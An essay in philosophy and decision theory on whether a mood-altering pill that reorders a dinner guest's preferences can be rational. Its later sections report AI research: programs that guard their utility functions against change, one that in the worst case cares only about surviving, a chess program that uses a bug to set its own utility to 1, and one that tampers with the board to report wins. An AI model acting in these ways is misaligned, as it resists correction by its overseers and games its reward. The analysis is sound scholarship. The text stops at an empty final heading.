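# Can a temporary change of mood or perception be rational self-improvement if it reorders your preferences?

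## What a preference ordering is and how a mood can change it

A preference ordering is a ranking of options from most to least preferred. Most people's rankings stay fairly steady from week to week, but they also shift for a few hours at a time. A shy person may want to sing after two glasses of wine, and someone eager to win an argument may no longer care about it after an hour of meditation. People often cause these shifts deliberately, with a drink, a drug, music or silence, knowing they will want different things while the effect lasts.

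This is awkward for decision theory, which studies how a person should choose given her preferences and beliefs. The usual advice is to choose whatever best serves her preferences. When one of the options would change those preferences, the advice leaves open whether she should go by the ones she has before the change or the ones she will have after it. Philosophers also question whether such a change can make someone better rather than merely different, and whether she remains the same person through it.

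### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

Preferences in this sense are comparative, so someone who prefers tea to coffee may dislike both. They are also facts about the person, not the drinks. *Preferences* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the concept across philosophy and economics, starts from three relations. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that the person ranks A above B. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that the person ranks them equally. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that the person ranks A at least as high as B. A set of these comparisons is an ordering if it meets two conditions.

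- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both), so that there is no pair on which she has no view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Daily life doesn't require complete preferences. Someone who knows which of five dishes she wants doesn't need to rank the other four. Some gaps in a ranking may also be impossible to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend.

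The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. (The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a stamp she prefers, however much she has already lost, and a critic can deny that.) Transitivity is a condition on the ranking someone holds at one time. At nine o'clock a person may rank speaking above leaving, and at midnight she may rank leaving above speaking. This change doesn't violate transitivity as long as each ranking is transitive on its own.

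A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. If we know only the order of a person's preferences, the gaps between the numbers have no meaning, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking of three things. To give the gaps meaning, decision theorists look at how a person ranks gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. The method uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

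Suppose a woman can walk to dinner or take the bus. A dry walk has a utility of 8 for her, a wet walk 0, and the bus 5 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is one in four, the expected utility of walking is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. That is higher than 5, so she walks. On this scale, a utility of 5 for the bus means that she would be indifferent between the bus and a walk with a five in eight chance of staying dry, since 5/8 × 8 = 5.

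Even so, these numbers, like degrees on a thermometer, have no natural zero or unit. We could double all her utilities, or add 3 to each, and they would still represent the same attitude to every gamble.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

If the forecast worsens and the chance of rain rises to one in two, the expected utility of walking falls to 4, so she takes the bus instead. But she still likes a dry walk best, the bus next and a wet walk least.

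Her earlier preference for walking over the bus was a derived preference, because it followed from her other preferences and a belief about the weather. Her dislike of getting wet may be derived too. She may mind because of her shoes, and care about the shoes because of what they cost. At some point she runs out of reasons and just likes one thing better than another. A fundamental preference is one like this, which she holds for its own sake and not because of beliefs about what it leads to.

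The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates two ways that beliefs can change derived preferences. One is through a belief about what an option causes. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities stops when she no longer thinks so. A belief about something the option doesn't affect can also change a preference. A trip to Florida becomes more attractive to someone who comes to expect sunshine there, although winning the trip doesn't change the weather.

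Not every change that follows a piece of news is a derived change, though. Imagine a keen sailor who hears that a friend has drowned and who loses all pleasure in boats, while judging sailing to be exactly as dangerous as she always did. The news caused her new preference but gave her no reason for it in terms of things she already wanted. If boats were something she cared about for their own sake, a fundamental preference has gone. (Some economists deny that this ever happens, and would look for a hidden change in her circumstances.)

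### What an induced state might change

An induced state is a temporary mood or way of perceiving that a person brings about on purpose. It might change preferences the way the forecast does, or the way the friend's drowning does.

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein grouped moods and emotions with hunger, pain and drug craving as visceral factors. By definition, these feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and change how desirable various goods and actions are relative to one another. Loewenstein distinguished them from tastes, which he described as information stored in memory about what is desirable. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection. Visceral factors come and go quickly with outside circumstances, depend on the chemical regulation of the brain, and imply no permanent change in how a person is disposed to behave. Loewenstein wrote that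 it is obvious whether I would rather be angry or calm, while whether I would be better off with different preferences is an abstract philosophical question.

An induced state seems to fall on both sides of that last contrast. A person who takes a drink to relax is choosing a pleasant feeling, which is easy to evaluate, and a different preference ranking for the evening, which is not. But Loewenstein's account may not fit this case well. Most of his examples are unpleasant states that nobody chose, such as heroin craving, and at high intensity they leave no room for deliberation. He thought that people cope fairly sensibly with weak states, and the effect of a glass of wine is weak by comparison.

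A mood could shift the relative desirability of things in more than one way. If a guest who usually sits quietly at dinners takes a pill and then wants to talk, several quite different changes could explain the new desire.

Her beliefs may have changed, so that she now thinks the other guests are friendly and expects them to like her remarks. This is the forecast case again, and her fundamental preferences may be unchanged.

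Or the guest believes everything she believed before, but no longer thinks about the possibility of a blunder. Loewenstein described a similar narrowing of attention. As a visceral factor grows stronger, it focuses a person's attention on the goods connected with it, other goods lose their value to her, and she tends to think more about herself and less about others. The guest could still wish not to embarrass her hosts without that wish affecting what she does.

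Or she still considers the possible blunder and thinks it as likely as ever, but gives the risk less weight. A mood can similarly change the weight she gives to delayed goods. In the standard economic model, a good that would be worth v today is worth v/(1 + r)^t after a delay of t, where r is the discount rate. Suppose a rested morning would be worth 6 to her if she could have it at once. At a rate of 0.2 a day, tomorrow's rest is worth 5 to her tonight; at a rate of 1, it is worth 3, and staying late looks much more attractive. The standard model applies one rate to every kind of good. If Loewenstein is right, a change in that rate can't fully describe a mood's effect, because a hungry person becomes impatient for food but would probably make the same choices as anyone else between money now and money later.

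A fourth possibility is that talking, which used to be an ordeal, has become fun. If she always wanted enjoyable evenings, talking now gives her something she already wanted.

A fundamental preference may also have changed, so that she now wants to speak for its own sake and would want to even if it gave her no pleasure and impressed nobody.

Each of these changes would make the guest talk, so we can't tell which has occurred just by watching her, but questions and small experiments might help. If a friend convinces her that the company is as unfriendly as before and she falls silent, the pill had changed her beliefs. If she would keep talking even after it stopped being fun, enjoyment does not fully explain why she talks. A single drink probably causes several of these changes at once.

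Whether the pill changes a guest's beliefs or her fundamental preferences affects what a critic can say. On the view descended from David Hume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, reason can fault a preference only if it is inconsistent with others or derives from a mistaken belief. A Humean can therefore object if the guest talks because the pill has made her misjudge the room. If the pill has given her a new fundamental preference, and her ranking is consistent, the Humean has no grounds to object.

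### Preferences about preferences

The guest herself may object to how she ranks her options. A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The usual example is the smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the daydreamer who would prefer not to long for what cannot happen. Such a person has grounds for criticising her own ranking by her own standards.

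There is some disagreement about what a second-order preference is a preference for. The economics working paper *Preference over preferences* uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. This definition suits economists because they can observe behaviour, but it seems to miss part of what the smoker wants. A guest who only wished to behave like a talkative person could force herself to talk. But if she wishes that she wanted to talk, forcing herself will not give her that desire, though a pill might.

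The philosopher Elijah Millgram argued in 1998 that a preference acquired in this way would not really be hers to act on. He imagined a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras that his company fits to its cars, because liking them helps him sell. Later he loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers how he came to like them and turns the car down. Millgram concluded from this that the liking was never genuine. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* replied that the objection fails in most cases of self-improvement, because people adjust their other preferences to fit the new one. It conceded that the argument does apply in one extreme case, "desiring at pill", in which someone acquires a desire by taking a preference-altering drug.

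### The dinner guest and her pill

One imaginary case of this extreme kind is enough to test the main positions. A guest at a dinner can speak, listen, or leave early. Her ordinary ranking, which she has outside any induced state, puts listening first and speaking last. A pill gives her an altered ranking for four hours, with speaking first.

| Option | Ordinary utility | Utility under the pill |
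|---|---|---|
| Listen | 6 | 5 |
| Leave early | 4 | 2 |
| Speak | 0 | 10 |

She acts on whichever ranking she has at the time, so she listens without the pill and speaks with it. This stipulation sets aside Millgram's doubt, because she acts on her wish to speak even if she knows where it came from. The case does not specify which of the possible changes produced the right-hand column, or whether she has a second-order preference for being a talker. The verdict on the pill may depend on either.

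The numbers get their meaning from her preferences over gambles. In her ordinary state, she is indifferent between leaving and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of listening and a 1/3 chance of having to speak, since 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4. Under the pill, she is indifferent between listening and a gamble with a 3/8 chance of speaking and a 5/8 chance of having to leave, since 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5.

The fact that 10 is more than 6 does not show that the evening with the pill is better, because the two rankings do not supply a common scale. If we halve every number in the right-hand column, we get 2.5 for listening, 1 for leaving and 5 for speaking. These numbers still describe the same woman on the pill, making the same choices and accepting the same gambles, but her best evening with the pill now scores lower than her best evening without it. To compare the columns, we would need a further assumption,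 for instance that both measure enjoyment in the same units.

We can subtract utilities within a single column, but the two columns give opposite results. The pill leaves her 6 worse off by her ordinary utilities, because she speaks (0) when she would have listened (6). It leaves her 5 better off by her altered utilities, because she speaks (10) when she would otherwise have listened (5). We cannot settle the matter by subtracting 5 from 6, for the reason just given.

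The effects of a temporary state can outlast it. The pill wears off after four hours, but a quarrel she starts over dessert may last longer, and so may a friendship or a job she accepts from the man on her left. Loewenstein pointed out that high-pressure salespeople insist on an immediate decision, presumably because they know that the feeling will fade, and the buyer still owns the car when it has. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose snacks in advance and found that their appetite at the time of choosing swayed them. They stated the principle that the preferences that should count are those that will prevail when the consequences arrive. By that principle, the guest has good reason to follow her altered ranking in what she says at the table, but little reason to follow it in deciding whether to move to another city. The principle is harder to apply if the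 evening itself changes what she will want next week.

Whether it is rational for the woman to take the pill is a separate question from whether her choices under it are rational. The first depends on her ordinary ranking at seven o'clock and her beliefs about what the pill will do. The second depends on her ranking at nine o'clock, when speaking comes first, so by the usual test she would be making a mistake if she went home instead. She could be foolish to take the pill and still make sensible choices for the four hours it lasts. She could also be wise to take it but choose badly afterwards, if the pill also clouds her judgement of what her remarks will lead to.

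Whether the guest has improved is a separate question from whether she chose rationally. Suppose someone offers her a large sum to take a different pill, one that makes her want to humiliate the person beside her. She may value the money enough, in her ordinary ranking, to accept, and she may then pursue her new aim with great skill, but few people would say she had become better. Or suppose a man who has not spoken kindly to his brother in years drinks from the wrong glass at dinner, and the drink changes his mood so that he apologizes. He may be better for it, even though he never decided to change his state and so made no choice that could be called rational.

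## The view that only circumstances changed, not preferences

One could argue that the dinner guest's two columns of numbers reflect the same preferences in different circumstances. A man who wants a coat in January but not in July wants to be comfortable all year, and only the weather has changed. A mood might also be a change in circumstances, but one inside the person. If so, the guest wants the same things at nine as she did at seven, and the pill changes only what speaking does for her.

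Pettigrew (2018) named this view the Unchanging Utility Solution in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and illustrated it with ice cream. He likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate best on Fridays. If a friend offers on a Monday to bring him a tub on Friday, he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives it to him changes. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. A guest who refuses the pill because she would then talk, which she hates, may be making the same mistake.

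### Stable tastes and changing prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) applied this idea to almost everything people do. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both understood very broadly.

In their model, people don't get utility directly from the things they buy. A household combines goods with its own time and skills to produce what it ultimately wants, such as music appreciation or social distinction. Stigler and Becker called these products commodities. In symbols,

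U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

The function U stays the same throughout a person's life. The amount of each commodity Z she can get from an hour or a dollar varies, and this changes the commodity's shadow price, which is what one more unit costs her.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music someone hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They replied that his taste stays the same and he gets better at appreciating music. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $20. If a beginner gets 2 units of music appreciation from an hour, each unit costs him $10. If he gets 4 units from an hour after years of concerts, each costs $5, so he consumes more of them.

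Stigler and Becker treated heroin in the same way, as an input into a commodity they called euphoria. Taking heroin now means the user will need more of it later to get the same euphoria. If his demand for euphoria falls only a little as the heroin required rises, he will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. They concluded that someone who accurately foresaw these effects and still chose heroin has more utility than he would have if somebody had stopped him.

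A pill taken for a dinner party seems easier to explain this way. Suppose the guest always wants good company, but on an ordinary night she dreads speaking and so says little. The pill takes away the dread, and she talks more, though she wants company no more than before. A skill built up over years is a poor model for a state that lasts four hours, but a mood can count among the "other inputs" in the formula. This account doesn't require everyone to have the same tastes, only that the guest's tastes stay the same for one evening.

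Stigler and Becker argued that an advertisement lowers a shadow price by making people believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product gives them more of what they want. A lower shadow price can therefore explain why the guest talks, but it doesn't show that she gets what she thinks she is getting.

### One scale for both evenings

Ordinary decision theory can already represent circumstances like these. In Pettigrew's formulation, a utility function assigns a number, U(a & s), to each combination of an act and a state of the world. A dry walk and a wet walk were two such combinations. We can treat elation as a state too, so that the guest's utility function assigns one number to each combination of what she does and how she feels.

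| Option | While calm | While elated |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | 6 | 3 |
| Leave early | 4 | 0 |
| Speak | 0 | 8 |

The calm column repeats her ordinary utilities. Each number in the elated column is 2 less than in her earlier column for the pill, which changes none of her choices. But all six numbers are on a single scale, so comparing 8 with 6 is now meaningful.

A gamble that mixes the two states gives it that meaning. Suppose the hosts ask the guest at seven o'clock to promise a speech, and she has a pill that works three times in four. If it fails, she will have to speak while calm. With these utilities, she is indifferent between making the promise and listening calmly all evening, since 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 0 = 6.

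She can now evaluate the pill like any other purchase. If it always works, it raises the value of her evening from 6 to 8, so she should take it if the price and the headache together lower her utility by less than 2. If it works only half the time, and she is free to listen whenever it fails, the expected utility of taking it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 before subtracting the price and the headache, so she should take it if they lower her utility by less than 1.

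This also removes the puzzle of the two subtractions. The pill seemed to leave her 6 worse off only because her evening on it was scored at 0, her ordinary utility for speaking. On the new scale, 0 is the utility of speaking while calm, and she won't be calm on the pill.

I think this is the best argument for the view. It explains much of ordinary life, such as why people put on music before a party, without needing a theory of changing selves. But it assumes that before taking the pill, the guest can assign a number to speaking while elated, and that she would assign the same number afterwards.

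### Which properties count

Unlike prices and scores, Dietrich and List's (2010) model in *Where do preferences come from?* represents what happens in the guest's mind when she changes her choice. A person choosing between options attends to only some of the options' properties. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient, and the set of them, M, her motivational state. Her preferences depend on M and on a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation. In state M, she prefers option x to option y if x's combination of salient properties ranks above y's.

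They illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. One person's weighing relation might be

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }.

She prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one when both healthiness and sweetness are salient, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness is salient. The weighing relation is the same in both cases.

The dinner guest fits this pattern if we give her options three properties. Speaking and listening both keep her in company, while only speaking lets her have her say and only speaking risks embarrassment. Suppose that company and embarrassment are salient when she is calm, and that company and having her say are salient when she is elated. Then one weighing relation is enough for the whole evening:

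{company, her say} > {company} > { } > {company, embarrassment}.

When she is calm, listening counts as company, speaking as company with embarrassment, and leaving as neither, so she listens. When she is elated, speaking counts as company and having her say, without the embarrassment, so she ranks it first.

On Dietrich and List's main reading, her preferences between speaking and listening do change, and only the weighing relation is stable. They also describe another reading, on which the weighing relation is itself a preference over the options as she perceives them. On that reading, she has one stable preference, and her perception of the dinner changes. They write that psychology may have to decide between the two.

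Even on the reading that suits the view best, the guest should be careful about the number 8. She still risks embarrassment after she stops noticing the risk. When she thinks about the evening at seven o'clock, all three properties may be salient to her, and she then has to decide where to rank {company, her say, embarrassment}. The ranking above leaves that open. If she ranks it below {company}, she has a reason to refuse the pill, even though she knows she would be delighted with herself at nine.

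### Moods that don't quarrel

The economist Schelling (1982), in his Tanner Lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave a different reason for thinking that ordinary moods do not change a person's values. Someone can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night, or spend days absorbed in a laboratory and then a weekend in the mountains. Schelling denied that such a person has unstable values, because the moods "do not discredit each other". After breakfast he has no interest in dinner, but he can still say sensibly what he wants for dinner. In this normal case, Schelling wrote, the person manages his moods much as a parent divides things among children, as if a timeless "superself" looked after a series of momentary selves and treated them evenly.

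Schelling contrasted this with Captain Ahab in the old film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and the blacksmith comes to close the wound by burning the stump with a hot iron. Ahab knows what is about to happen and begs not to have it done. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and later he shows no sign of resenting it. A more everyday case is the smoker who sometimes wants a cigarette but the rest of the time wants never to smoke, even when he will want to. In cases like these, Schelling saw selves that take turns in command and try to frustrate one another, with no neutral judge among them.

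He illustrates the difference with a hotel room. A traveller who expects to want to watch a late film normally asks for a room with a television, but another traveller expects the same desire and for that reason asks for a room without one. We could apply the same test to the dinner guest. Her moods conflict if at seven o'clock she asks a friend to take her home as soon as she starts telling stories, but not if she is happy to let her nine o'clock wishes decide what she does at nine.

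Schelling is therefore only a partial ally of Stigler and Becker. He thought the normal case was common, but he also noted that their formulation rules out the conflict he was lecturing about. He did not consider every mood harmless. He described people who are exhilarated as "all there" but too much, like a map that is too brightly lit in some places. Anger, infatuation and religious fervour can raise one value above all the others for a while, and people in their grip propose marriage or join the foreign legion. In an example close to the guest's case, a drunk man tells his friends to ignore his earlier, sober self, who never had the courage to speak out about his wife or his employer. Schelling observed that the friends usually feel bound to the sober man, who will want an explanation tomorrow. A pill that makes someone talkative could lead to an evening like this or to a harmless one.

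### Whether every reversal fits

We could describe any change of choice as a change of circumstances. If a woman picks tea today and coffee tomorrow, we can say that she always preferred tea on the first day and coffee on the second. We could say the same kind of thing about anyone, whatever they chose, so we learn nothing about her from it.

Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis can't be proved directly, and that in one sense it is trivial, because it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. They asked readers to judge it by its results. They argued that an appeal to changed tastes can explain anything, whereas an appeal to prices has to respect the rule that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. If the guest takes pills for the sake of good company, the rule implies that she will take fewer when she can get it with less money or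 effort, such as at a dinner with old friends. If she takes just as many, good company was the wrong commodity. An economist could then propose another, and the theory doesn't limit how often he may do so.

The reason-based model has a similar weakness and a clearer remedy. Dietrich and List admit that it could seem to explain almost anything, but answer that it makes predictions once we add hypotheses about which situations make which properties salient. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, worked out which choices would refute a model of this kind. In their model, the ranking of attributes never changes, so a person who considers the same attributes relevant on two occasions must choose the same way both times. They say that without the fixed ranking an observer would have too much freedom to explain away a reversal. But the fixed ranking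 also means that nobody in the model can keep considering an attribute relevant and come to feel differently about it. A guest who used to find the attention of a whole table unpleasant, and now loves it, seems to have done this.

A defender might say instead that the mood gives the guest new information. Dietrich and List explain why this can't work in general. Someone who learns in the standard way must already have given some probability to each possibility she learns about, so she can't have been unaware of it. She also rules possibilities out as she learns and doesn't normally get them back, but moods come and go. The guest would have to learn something at eight o'clock, unlearn it at midnight, and learn it again at the next party. A person whose preferences shift only with information would also have no reason to bind himself in advance, as an alcoholic does when he avoids a bar because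 he expects the wine there to tempt him.

Treating elation as a state avoids these problems and can be tested. If only the guest's circumstances have changed, she should rank the six combinations in the table the same way at seven and at nine. Even while telling a story at nine, she should agree that listening would have suited her better if the pill had failed. If she instead says at nine that she ought to speak up at every dinner, calm or not, and that her quiet evenings were a waste, then her ranking has changed, and the weather is no longer a good comparison. We could save the view by splitting each combination into a version judged at seven and a version judged at nine, but then no answer she gave could count against it.

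We should expect some drugs to change preferences directly, as well as the conditions for satisfying them. If preferences are brain states, a chemical that acts on the brain may well alter them.

### What the guest would have to value throughout

Pettigrew accepts the view for ice cream but rejects it as a general theory. His test case is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her fairly well. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

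In the ice cream example, Pettigrew wants the pleasure of eating on both days, but it is harder to name anything that Aneri values throughout. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting whatever she prefers at the time. This may seem to leave the original problem in place, because what she prefers still changes. He thinks a defender of the view can answer by scoring each moment of her life by how far it gives her what she wants at that moment, and then combining the scores, for instance by adding them up.

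But this method puts too much weight on getting what one wants at the time. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel, takes no pleasure in half-written ones, and expects to stop caring about the novel once it is finished. She would never have what she wants while she wants it, so the method counts against writing the book, though it would surely be reasonable for her to write it. Suppose the guest at the dinner cares at seven o'clock about keeping a friend's secret, tells it cheerfully at nine, and never thinks of it again. She does what she wants at each moment, but she has still given away the secret she cared about keeping.

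A defender could reply that the score given at each moment should cover the whole life, not just that moment. Chinara's years of wanting the finished book would then count in its favour. Pettigrew is content with this reply, but he points out that the defender has given up the original claim. The defender now accepts that Chinara's values change and averages them, which is a version of Pettigrew's own theory.

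Pettigrew also objects that the method makes it too easy to change one's values. It requires Aneri to join the police because of that very slight advantage, however far her values would have to move. The method gives her present values no special protection, and he doubts that someone really values a thing if she would accept any change in her values that made them easier to satisfy. Under the same method, if a second pill would make the guest blissfully happy to watch a candle for four hours, and the bliss scored 9, she ought to choose the candle over both the conversation and the company. The objection is weaker for one evening than for a career, since she would give up little of what she cares about by spending four hours with a candle. It would have its full force if the second pill were permanent.

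The guest could answer that she gives an evening with a candle a 2, whatever she would think of it at the time. Pettigrew considers a general form of this answer, on which a person's present utilities already include whatever weight she gives to her values at other times. He allows that it would be correct if utilities were only a summary of her preferences. He rejects it because he thinks preferences are based on beliefs and values, and values change. Whether or not he is right, the answer changes what the numbers mean. If the 2 leaves out how good the evening with the candle would seem to her at the time, then the 8 for speaking while elated can't include how good that evening will seem to her at nine. Both numbers are then judgments she makes at seven o'clock, with the preferences she has before she takes anything.

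## The view that a rational agent protects the preferences it has

If the guest can only judge the pill at seven o'clock, by what she cares about then, one can argue that she shouldn't take it. By her ordinary ranking, the pill would replace an evening of listening, worth 6, with an evening of speaking, worth 0. She would rate her own speech 10 after taking the pill, but that score doesn't count in its favor, because it belongs to a ranking she doesn't have yet and doesn't want to satisfy.

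The argument applies to any agent, which in this literature means anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person or a computer program. The argument has four steps.

1. An agent judges its options by the utility function it has when it chooses.
2. What the agent does later depends on the utility function it has later.
3. If the later function ranks things differently, the agent will sometimes pick outcomes that the present function ranks lower, and it will never pick better ones.
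4. So, by the present function, the change is normally a loss.

The third step follows from what "best" means. Let u be the present utility function and v the altered one. Let a be the option that scores highest by u, and b the option that scores highest by v. Then

loss from the change = u(a) − u(b) ≥ 0,

because no option scores higher by u than a does. For the guest, the loss is 6 − 0 = 6. If the pill works only half the time, her expected loss is 3.

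The loss can also be zero. A milder pill might move speaking above leaving but leave listening first. Her ranking would change, but she would still listen all evening, so she would have no reason to refuse the pill. The argument gives her a reason to protect only the preferences that affect what she will do.

The argument also assumes that she has the same options and information either way, and that she cares about what happens at the dinner but not about the state she is in. If she enjoyed elation for its own sake, her present preferences might favour the pill. The guest who gave 8 to speaking while elated could take the pill without conflict because her utility function covered both states and stayed the same all evening. The four steps count against a pill only if the pill replaces the utility function itself.

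### Self-improving programs and Gandhi's pill

Much of the work on this argument comes from artificial intelligence research, because a program could in principle rewrite its own goals far more thoroughly than a person can. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them, including a tendency to protect its utility function.

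In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that a program that finds a faster way to calculate will perform better from then on, while one that alters its goals, even subtly, may behave badly by its present standard for the whole of its future. He imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Omohundro concluded that a program would want to study itself closely and get clear about its goals before changing anything. The guest would be wise to do the same before she swallows the pill, but people are rarely clear about their goals. If she isn't sure whether she likes listening or is just used to it, she can't say how much she would lose by taking the pill.

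He allowed a few exceptions, which he considered odd, such as an agent that makes itself vengeful so that others will leave it alone.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill, he will probably refuse it. They argued that most utility functions should be stable in the same way if the agent correctly predicts what a change will do to it.

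Gandhi might refuse the pill because he expects it to cause deaths. He might also hate the thought of being a man who wants to kill. To separate these motives, suppose he would be locked alone in a room until the pill wore off. Nobody would die, so the four steps would give him no reason to refuse. If he still refused, he would be acting on a second-order preference. The guest could have one too. She might not care much what she says at one dinner but still hate to become someone who holds forth.

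Yudkowsky and colleagues didn't think values should stay fixed forever. They pointed out that people regard past changes in moral values as progress, and that an AI programmed with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they thought most random changes would be worse than no change. Their claim about Gandhi is a prediction about what an agent will do, so someone can accept it and still believe that the agent's values ought to change.

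### Hibbard's proof

The computer scientist Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. An agent in his model follows a policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks an action. The policy also picks the policy that the agent will follow next, so the agent can rewrite itself at every step. Suppose that after a history h, policy π picks action a and next policy π′. The value of π is then

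v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha),

where u(h) is the utility of the present moment and γ is a discount for delay, between 0 and 1. If the result of the action is uncertain, the last term is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The formula contains only one utility function, so whatever the agent turns into, the formula scores its future by the u it started with.

Hibbard proved that the best policy by this measure never replaces itself. If switching to another policy had a higher value, that policy would have to do strictly better than the original in some later situation. But the original by definition picks the action and the next policy with the highest value in every situation, so no other policy can do better.

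He assumed that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The last two assumptions often fail at dinners, where other guests read faces, hosts refill glasses, and people accept a drink just because it is there.

Hibbard's proof covers the discount as well as the utility function, so it implies that the guest should also refuse a pill that only makes her more impatient. An agent can still learn, though. Hibbard noted that an agent improves its beliefs by looking back at what has happened, but evaluates a new utility function by looking forward. The proof gives the guest no reason to refuse a drug that only helps her see, correctly, that the company is friendly.

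### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked when an agent would protect its goals. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be any function with values between 0 and 1. They compared three kinds of agent, measuring each one's performance by the utility function it had at the start.

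A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to give itself a function that assigns 1 to everything. With a discount factor of γ, its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, or 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets the program submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program submits the command and then has no reason to win another game. They warned that in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting utility.

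A person is hedonistic in this sense if she scores each moment of her life by what she wants at that moment. Under this method, Pettigrew's Aneri had to join the police, and the dinner guest would have had to watch a candle.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it changes itself. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident.

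A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it foresees that its later self will act on any new one it adopts. Everitt and colleagues proved that any later version of such an agent will do as well by the original function as the unmodified agent would have. The agent may rewrite itself to calculate faster, or even adopt a rule that would go wrong in situations it will never reach. But a realistic chess program leaves the bug alone, because using it would make its later self worse at winning.

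The dinner guest could reason in any of these ways.

| Kind of agent | Ranking she judges by | What she expects to do on the pill | Score with the pill | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one she will have at nine | Speak | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | The one she has at seven | Listen | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one she has at seven | Speak | 0 | 6 |

The ignorant guest is like someone who is sure a third drink won't affect her. She doesn't object to the pill, so she may take it out of politeness, and by her own standard she ends up with the realistic guest's 0.

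The hedonistic guest has to compare 10 with 6, although her two rankings share no scale. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that every utility function lies between 0 and 1. If we rescale each of the guest's rankings to run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, her best evening scores 1 on both, and she has no reason to prefer either ranking.

Everitt and colleagues admitted that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, since they defined a realistic agent as one that maximizes expected utility as measured by its present utility function. Hibbard had shown that at least one best policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues extended this result by showing that every best policy of a realistic agent is safe, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

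So the theorems don't prove that a rational agent must be realistic. A defender of that claim has to argue for the first of the four steps. Pettigrew's doubt about Aneri supplies one argument, since a hedonistic agent would also trade its goals for any that were easier to satisfy. A critic could answer that the guest at nine has the better claim to decide about nine o'clock, since she will live through it. But if the guest agrees with this at seven, deferring to her later self is already one of her preferences, and her utilities should reflect it. If she doesn't agree, the critic has to explain why she should satisfy preferences she doesn't have.

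The assumptions behind the result about realistic agents also limit how far it applies to people. The agent must know what each change will do to it. Its utility can't depend on which utility function it has, so it can't have second-order preferences. The change can't affect what the agent observes, which rules out any pill that makes food taste better. Only the agent can change itself, so the model doesn't cover a state that wears off by itself.

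The result also concerns only changes to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reported wins. Omohundro thought the danger depends on the goal. A program whose goal is to maximize its win counter can simply raise the counter, but doing so gains nothing for a program whose goal is to win games. Similarly, a drink that makes every face at the table look friendly gives a guest what she wants if she only wants to feel liked, but not if she wants the others to like her.

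### Charlie refuses a cure

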